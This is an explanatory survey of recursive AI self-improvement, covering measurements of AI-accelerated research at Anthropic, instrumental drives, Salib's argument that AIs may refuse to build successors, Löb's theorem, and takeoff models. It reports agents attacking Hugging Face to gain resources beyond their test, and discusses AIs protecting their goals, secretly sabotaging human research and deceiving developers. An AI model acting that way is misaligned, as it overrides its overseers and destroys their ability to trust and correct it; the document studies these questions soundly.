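A loop that improves only software is limited to the chips it already has. Adding more chips involves manufacturing, construction and electricity supply, which *From AGI to ASI* says nobody can speed up without limit. A more intelligent system could design better chips and find faster ways to build, but it would still have to wait for machines and buildings.

Money and public consent could run short first. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. They also say AI investment could outgrow what the economy can pay for.

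Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that any real system must eventually meet physical limits. Hardware has a maximum speed, and Chan and colleagues add that some problems have to be solved in sequence, so a million more researchers cannot start on the tenth step before somebody finishes the ninth. Eth and Davidson's comparison with the brain suggests that the physical limits may still be far away.

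### Problems that stay hard for any mind

Some sceptics appeal to computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For certain problems, the best known exact methods take about 2ⁿ steps for n items. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time, and one a million times as fast about twenty. If important problems are like this, even an extremely powerful AI might do little better than people. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, recommends this notion of hardness as a more reliable guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence.

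The theorems are sound but too weak to support this argument. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that they mainly concern methods that solve every case of a problem, as the cases grow without limit. A delivery company needs only a good route through the towns it serves, not the shortest route through every imaginable set of towns. Go programs beat the best human players without playing perfectly. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, adds that the sceptical argument leaves out the extra resources an AI could acquire and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

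Some limits remain despite these replies. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so each tenfold improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by only about the same amount of time. Even a brilliant forecaster could not predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

The important problem for self-improvement is designing a better AI, and *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that there is a significant probability that creating general AI from scratch is intractable. Evolution's success, the usual counterexample, may be weak evidence, because no one would exist to consider the question on a planet where evolution failed. This is a fair criticism of Chalmers's appeal to evolution. But AI developers modify designs that already work instead of starting from scratch, and training improves the weights through many small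 adjustments. If each better design took exponentially more searching, software efficiency would hardly have risen as research effort grew, and r would be close to zero. The available estimates of r, though flawed, are much higher than that.

### What delays, caps or prevents an acceleration

Training runs, chip factories, power stations and slow physical experiments mainly delay an acceleration. Each round of self-improvement takes longer but still produces a better system.

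A fixed share of human work and a σ slightly below 1 each cap the speed of progress. Physical limits and intractable problems cap how far it can go. These caps can still leave room for a great deal of change. In simulations that hold compute constant, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* finds that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times its recent pace and might be more than ten times. It finds that reaching 30 times would require a major new paradigm.

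The limits that could prevent an acceleration altogether are a strong dependence on large experiments, a shortage of data that AI cannot make for itself, and tests too poor to identify a better successor. The first has the most developed case and is the easiest to investigate. A company could randomly vary how much labour and compute its research teams get and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

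## What measurements of AI-driven AI research show

AI can make researchers more productive without making models improve faster, and models can improve faster for a year or two without an intelligence explosion. By November 2026, there was strong evidence that AI helps researchers, fairly good evidence that it speeds up overall progress at one company, Anthropic, and little evidence on whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

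### How much AI helps researchers

In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers could use AI on only some of their 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. The tools they used are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. It is still a good reason to be wary of people's estimates of their own productivity.

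Much of the more recent evidence consists of such estimates. In a survey of AI use by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The speedup probably overstates the gain in value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the increase would mean for research output if each line were as good and as concise as before. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code produces less than eight times the research. For example, if output is the square root of code multiplied by all other work, eight times the code with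 the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Every model Kwa tried gave a factor of more than 2. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the one about quality is especially doubtful, since AI agents can easily write more code than a task needs.

Anthropic also reports large gains on its internal tests. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. In another test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody outside the company has audited these figures. Engineers have presumably already tuned the code for Anthropic's largest training runs, so a model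 could not speed that up nearly as much.

The claim that Claude made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive is harder to interpret. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim literally means that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post concludes that a gain this large is very unlikely. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey for having a small sample and poorly framed questions, and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

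In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, although people still supervised that work and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data cannot show whether the share will level off before then, and the last tasks to automate may well be the hardest.

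OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The company's next goal is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

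Independent tests of autonomous research are rare. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that Salvaggio described. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show how AI could greatly speed up a laboratory's work without being able to run the laboratory, since an agent that builds experiments quickly is useful to someone who knows which experiments to build.

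### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To find out whether this help makes models improve faster, researchers have to measure the models themselves. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the assessment, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

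The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's method takes a table of models' test scores and assumes that a model's expected score on a test, as a fraction of full marks, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit the whole table. If C equals D, the model should get half marks. Because the tests overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same test, and developers can add harder tests when the old ones become too easy.

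METR then found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the later rate as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

The answer depends on which models and methods go into it:

| What the estimate covers | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
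|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| The same question with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's models without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |

The figure of 1.7 comes from Anthropic's technical document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher estimate to having data on newer models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

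The range of 1.1 to 2.9, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights, is more informative than the confidence interval because it shows how the estimate changes when METR does the analysis differently. The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration.

METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when it includes all developers' models, and METR suggests two explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would distort the comparison. The difference could also be real, with Anthropic accelerating more than its rivals.

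Epoch's public index shows less sign of acceleration. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimated trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. But the index leaves out unreleased models, which account for part of the acceleration that METR found.

People also dispute whether progress accelerated steadily or jumped once, when Anthropic moved to a new and more capable family of models called Mythos in 2026. On a graph with few points, a one-time jump followed by progress at the old pace could look like steady acceleration. Thezvi thinks people could defend this explanation using public models alone, but not after METR added the internal ones. When dprkay redrew the graph, a jump at Mythos also fitted well if progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading,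 AI research did speed up, but by less than the headline figure, and part of the gain would not recur.

Some errors could affect every row of the table. The index mainly covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster. METR also lists reasons its figure could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that measurement is becoming harder in general. They base this on METR's tests of publicly available models, which also show rapid gains in the skills that AI research needs.

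According to thezvi, METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The result seems more credible because it was unexpected.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

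It is hard to tell whether AI tools caused an acceleration in AI progress, because other advances can cause one too. Epoch found that its public index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. That earlier acceleration was almost as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, but AI tools were too weak at the time to have caused much of it. A new training method can also speed up progress, and the pace may then return to normal once developers have used up the easy gains.

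The evidence that AI is responsible this time is mostly indirect, at least in what Anthropic allowed METR to publish. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not make the whole company equally more productive.

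Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. His statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important conclusion, that AI caused the acceleration.

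Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its models were nearing full marks on its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR read. The central estimate in the private version was also just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

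METR said publicly that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 still gave an estimate of only "at least 1.5 times", according to thezvi. The gap between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's own safety rules set a threshold near 2.

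Those rules define "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, concludes from the published version that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

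Cotra's conclusion depends on the baseline. The rule compares today's progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, but acknowledges that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. If an earlier sustained rate was faster, doubling the pace of that period would not satisfy the rule. The confidence interval also extends well below 2, so "about to cross" and "already across" are both defensible readings of the data.

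### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

METR saw no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted METR's detailed analysis of these bottlenecks. Even if the finding is right, progress could continue without accelerating.

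In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) strongly concludes that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because it is already better at the work and improving faster than he had expected. But he only moderately raises his estimate of the chance that an intelligence explosion will follow. He splits the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models.

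Davidson thinks the assessment provides good evidence that better models supply more labour. It tells him less about whether labour can make up for scarce experiments. A doubling of progress rules out the view that compute allows hardly any speed-up, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. (Anthropic's supply of chips was presumably growing during the assessment, so the doubling did not test what happens when it stays fixed.)

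He also argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they had believed, because progress did get faster and some part of the loop must be stronger than they thought. This follows only if that part stays strong. If much of the gain came from a new training method or from the move to Mythos, progress was easier for a year and could become harder again.

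Cotra goes further, first estimating how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. Suppose each contributed half of the earlier pace. For the total to double while compute grows at its old rate, the contribution from algorithms has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the earlier pace. If algorithms contributed two-thirds at the start, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, including about how much of the acceleration AI caused, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

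If experiments and researchers matter equally in finding better algorithms, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour. Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is about 10 times the labour, as if each researcher worked ten times as fast.

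She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain in the staff polls, but the match is weak support because METR put little trust in the polls. Her calculation also depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If they count for two-thirds of the research effort instead of half, the labour has to rise 8- to 27-fold, even before the easier discoveries run out.

Cotra extrapolates that better AI will speed up the researchers even more, which will bring still better AI. If the acceleration compounds this way, she writes, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the doubling is real, that AI caused most of it, and that further gains will keep raising the pace.

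The last assumption makes a large difference, and one observed doubling of the pace is consistent with each of the following cases. At twice the old pace, progress that used to take two years takes 12 months. If every such step doubles the pace again, the next steps take 6 months and then 3, and any number of steps would fit into two years. If every step raises the pace by only 20 per cent, the next steps take 10 months and then about 8, and any number would fit into six years. If the pace stays at its new level, every step takes 12 months.

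It is unclear from Cotra's numbers whether the loop is strong enough. If a tenfold rise in research labour is spread over the 29 points that Anthropic's index gained in a year, labour rises by about 8 per cent per point. That is between the thresholds of 7 and 15 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues derived from their calibration under different assumptions. The comparison is rough because the two indexes may not use the same scale. It also overstates the loop's strength, because some of the tenfold gain must have come before that year.

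Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR published, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks they moved in the right direction but worries that some went too far. He thinks there is a somewhat less than 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027.

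Naam, who argued in 2010 that Intel was already improving itself, remains sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology, but sees the growing resources needed to maintain it as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. One of his arguments, written in September before METR's assessment, was that the data showed no acceleration. That argument is weaker now, at least for Anthropic, but his estimate of the loop's strength does not depend on it entirely, because progress could accelerate once even if the loop fades.

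Naam's evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* comes from how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's benchmark results had predicted. Naam blames the benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released anything as detailed.

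His evidence is compatible with METR's. METR measured how fast models improve on well-specified tasks, while OpenAI's data concern how long an AI can work on real research before it fails. An assistant that handles only short pieces of a project can still save its users a lot of time. But if people must keep choosing and combining the pieces, their share of the work will limit how much research can speed up, even if the models' scores keep rising at the new pace.

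## Whether an AI would choose to build a stronger successor

Developers currently decide whether to train the next model, and competition gives them strong reasons to do it. As AI systems take over more of the research, continued improvement may also depend on whether building something stronger would serve the systems' own goals. Writers on this question often describe AI systems as wanting or fearing things. They mean that a system acts as if it had such motives, whether or not it feels anything.

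### Why most goals favour improvement

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves. He called this a "drive", a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. A system that improves its own software benefits in everything it does afterwards, so even an improvement that takes a lot of resources can be worthwhile. He also expected almost all systems to protect their goals from modification.

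In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described these tendencies as instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. A machine might have almost any final goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, and better reasoning would help with nearly all such goals. Keeping the same final goal also helps, because a machine that stops caring about pi will stop calculating its digits.

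Bostrom allowed that an agent might not always seek more intelligence, since intelligence takes time and computing power to acquire, and an agent that can get reliable expert advice may need little of its own. A sea squirt larva, for example, needs less of its brain once it has permanently attached itself to a rock, and it digests part of it. Bostrom expected the motive to become more intelligent to be strongest in an agent with fairly unbounded goals that had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

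Some recent behaviour fits this account. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful to them. But they were acquiring resources rather than redesigning themselves.

### When improvement threatens the goal

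An AI's efforts to improve itself can conflict with keeping its goals if an improvement might change them. Omohundro recognized that a system that made a mistake in rewriting the description of its goals would then pursue different ones, which would be a catastrophe by its current standards. He expected systems to study such changes carefully before making them.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AI systems would refuse to build more capable successors. People worry that an AI more capable than they are might have different goals and take the resources they need. An AI would face the same risk from a more capable successor.

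Salib imagines an AI that people trained to make paper clips. It did well in training by bending metal, and it learned to value bending. It then trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI values bending, so the two compete for metal.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and they have observed it in simple systems. Salib describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

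How much this danger should deter a system depends on its goal. Suppose a successor would achieve ten times as much as the original if it shared the original's goal, and nothing if it did not. Building the successor would then achieve more on average if the chance of a shared goal were above 10 per cent. But if the goal were only to make a fixed number of paper clips, and the original had a 90 per cent chance of doing so alone, the chance of a shared goal would have to be above 90 per cent. Salib's argument is therefore weaker for the unbounded goals that concerned Bostrom, although even a system with such a goal might wait if the odds were likely to improve.

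### Salib's conditions

Whether a system would refuse to build a stronger successor depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and aligning a successor, which means reliably giving it the same goals. A system that recognizes the risk first will wait until it can do the other two. One that can improve itself first will start, then stop when it recognizes the risk. If it learns to align successors first, it has no reason to stop.

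Salib thinks recognizing the risk is easier than improving AI, and alignment is the hardest of the three. Most people can understand why a powerful AI might be dangerous, and GPT-4 could explain it, but few people can advance the state of the art in AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Progress has not levelled off so far, but this hardly tests the prediction, because people have been deciding whether to build stronger AI.

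Salib also argues that deliberate self-improvement requires a system to understand its own goals, and that this understanding is enough to recognize the risk. But the Darwin Gödel Machine and A-Evolve-Training improved AI systems by trying changes and checking the scores. In a footnote, Salib excludes AI tools that people use to improve AI, though he calls them a serious danger. His argument therefore does not cover most of today's self-improvement.

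### Safer ways to improve

A system that alters itself instead of building a separate successor still faces the problem, because retraining can change its goals too. Salib points out that the changed system would not want to change back. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly says that for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, its future self is just another part of the environment.

A system can alter itself with less risk by giving itself better tools without changing its weights, or by running exact copies of itself. But Salib argues that copies may become rivals. If the original's goal is to maximize the amount of metal it bends itself, each copy will try to do the bending itself. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intended. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) similarly predicts that a system will be more certain of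 its own commitment to its goals than of its copies'.

Salib accepts that faster hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, though he thinks a much faster mind might develop new priorities. This concession is significant because extra speed alone could let a cautious system do much more research before it had to risk creating a mind with different goals.

An AI might also solve alignment for its own case. Salib thinks this would be about as hard for an AI as for people, so if it turned out to be easy, people would probably solve it too. But people have to work out what they value and get a very different kind of mind to value it, whereas an AI could start with its own weights, make small changes and test the result after each one. Salib's best reply is that a system's learned goals are spread across billions of weights in a form nobody can yet interpret, so the tests might miss a change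 in those goals. If the AI solved its problem before people solved theirs, it could keep improving itself while its goals still differed from people's.

### What an agent can prove about its successor

The most demanding AI would act only when it could prove that the action served its goal. Suppose it wants to build a successor that works the same way. It cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, because a more capable successor will find proofs it has not thought of. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this problem of trust, which recurs with every later generation. The name refers to each generation repeating the pattern, like a tile.

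For every statement X, the guarantee has the form

if the successor's axioms prove X, then X is true.

A successor that reasons as powerfully as the original might use the same axioms. The original would then have to prove that anything provable from its own axioms is true, which a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules out. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, if a system at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. If X is the statement 0 = 1, a system that could prove this guarantee could also prove that 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove the guarantee for every X.

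The original AI could prove the guarantee for a successor with weaker axioms. But that successor would need its own successor to have still weaker axioms, and after enough generations the axioms would be too weak to be useful.

The same difficulty arises when a machine rewrites its own code, as the Gödel machine does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that such a machine cannot affirm that even its present reasoning is sound. As one remedy, it considers letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean putting some of its code off limits. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two that avoid the problem.

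Löb's theorem prevents the original from getting this kind of proof that its successor won't reason badly, but it does not imply that the successor will reason badly. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

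An agent that reasons with probabilities can build a successor when it is confident enough, though small risks add up over many generations. If each successor has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the goal, the goal has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance, that rises to about 90 per cent. Today's AI systems make changes without first requiring a proof, so Löb's theorem does not limit them. A cautious system's practical problem would be finding good evidence for a figure as high as 99.9 per cent.

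### Competition and control

A cautious system might still build a stronger successor if it expected a rival to build one first. Salib thinks AI systems may be better than people at avoiding such a race. They could show each other their code, and a system could predict what an exact copy of itself would do. There may also be only a few such systems at first.

He suggests that AI systems might even hold back human researchers by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. Developers could easily mistake this for ideas getting harder to find. But the systems would have to deceive their developers for a long time and stop every other laboratory from continuing.

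A commenter on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* objects that if AI systems become able to improve themselves, their developers will have them do it, and that this has already started in some ways. Developers can retrain a model that refuses to help, or use a different one.

A system's own goals matter more as it takes over choosing the training data, designing the tests and deciding which version to keep. Instead of refusing to build a stronger successor, the system could then build one and try to pass on its own goals rather than the developer's.

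### Selection without intention

Traits can spread through generations of AI systems even if no system is trying to spread them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this with programs that design their own successors. People do not control what the successors are like, but they decide how much computing power each program's successors get. This amount is the program's fitness.

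Suppose two programs start with equal shares of the computing power. The first has a fitness of 3, but its descendants all have a fitness of 1. The second has a fitness of 1.5, but its descendants all have a fitness of 2. After one generation, the first line is twice as large as the second. After five, the first has grown 3-fold and the second 24-fold (before scaling both to fit the available computing power). Skill at designing successors can therefore spread even if people reward only current performance. Because the programs produce the changes in their descendants, selection can improve the source of those changes too, whereas selecting strong animals does not improve the mutations they produce.

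In Harris's model, a program that can never produce a successor has a fitness of zero. If people keep giving computing power to other lines of programs, programs that refuse in the way Salib describes would disappear from the population.

However, selection does not guarantee progress, because programs may design worse and worse successors until fitness falls to zero. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if that value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then produces only copies of itself. Under these conditions, the population eventually consists almost entirely of locked copies, which are very fit but no longer redesign themselves.

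Fitness can also differ from usefulness to people. Suppose people's judgements reward both real usefulness and skill at deceiving the judges, and programs can approach the maximum of both at once. With locked copies, both then rise towards their maximum, even if no program plans to make its successors deceptive. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests. This would remove the selection for deceiving people, though programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests.

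The model leaves out a lot, including programs that communicate, combine their code or adapt their designs to what people do. Its main results also describe what happens after very many generations, but a laboratory might change its methods after only a few.

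## Rival models of how a takeoff could run

People who agree that AI may come to do its own research still disagree about what would happen next. Their models differ in which feedback loops they include, how fast the process runs, how many people or organizations share in it, and what its early signs would be.

| Model | What feeds back | Speed | Who shares in it | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
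| One project races ahead | An AI redesigns itself | Days to months | One project | A laboratory's private models pull away from everyone else's |
| Improvements spread | Tools across the economy improve one another | The economy comes to double in weeks or months | Many firms and countries | Many industries speed up together |
| Continuous growth | Weaker AI speeds up research and production first | Years | Several developers and their customers | World output doubles in four years |
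| Compute-driven automation | Automation pays for more chips and research | Years to decades | Left open | Investment and the share of automated tasks both climb |
| Three industrial loops | AI improves software, then chip technology, then chip production | Months for software, years for factories | Few at first, more as factories matter | Software speeds up before chip output does |
| Specialized services | Automated research tools improve other tools | Possibly fast | Many providers and users | People go on combining tools for limited tasks |
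| Normal technology | Ordinary feedback from use | Decades | Whoever adopts it | Abilities rise much faster than adoption |
| Sudden jump | Nothing needs to | One discovery or release | Whoever gets there first | A result far above the trend, then the old pace |

The usual labels for takeoff speed can mislead. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The "slow" takeoff that Paul Christiano expects would be moderate by Bostrom's definition, and would still involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

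### One project races ahead

In a 2008 online debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI could leave the rest of the world behind. In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky argued that a machine that can redesign itself improves faster as it gets more intelligent, so even one that starts behind will eventually overtake anything that grows more slowly. On this view, if the difference in growth rates is large enough, one computer could go from below human level to taking over the world in a few days.

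In Yudkowsky's own version, an AI would take off once it was strong enough to improve its own design, and below that threshold it would stay where it was. He refused to estimate the speed from past economic growth. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would start doubling about every seven years. But he saw no reason to assume a doubling time as long as a month for an AI that thought millions of times faster than people and could build molecular factories.

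In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom linked the speed of a takeoff to the number of projects that take part in it. If a takeoff lasts days, a project a few months ahead will probably finish before the next one starts, but a takeoff that lasts decades gives rivals time to catch up.

Several things have turned out differently. The debate was largely about an AI whose program people would write by hand, but today's leading systems come from training runs that only large companies can afford, and several of those companies are close to one another in capability. AI also began to speed up research while people were still doing much of the work. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which is far short of a leap within days. The possibility of a laboratory's lead growing out of public view does fit, because developers use some models internally before releasing them, or never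 release them.

The model is hard to test in advance because it predicts few other signs. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected economic growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Steady growth therefore fits his view as well as it fits the view that nothing dramatic will happen.

### Improvements from many sources

Hanson asked why anyone should expect such a burst from one project. He imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It sells almost nothing, uses each improved tool on the others, and plans to emerge when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson observed that people have always used tools to improve other tools, but the resulting bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. At most three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on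 world economic growth.

Engelbart's team was Hanson's nearest real example of UberTool. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

The three exceptions were the arrival of humans, farming and industry. By Hanson's estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, the farming economy about every 900 years and the industrial economy about every 15. Farming therefore raised the growth rate roughly 280-fold, and industry 60-fold. Another increase in that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson therefore disagreed with Yudkowsky less about whether growth could become extremely fast than about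 who would share in it. Humans displaced their nearest rivals, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between the winners and everyone else. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily between groups.

Hanson also checked Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process that does the designing matter most, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, and much less with cells, sex, writing and science. He found that farming and industry had each sped up growth by about as much as the arrival of humans. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers.

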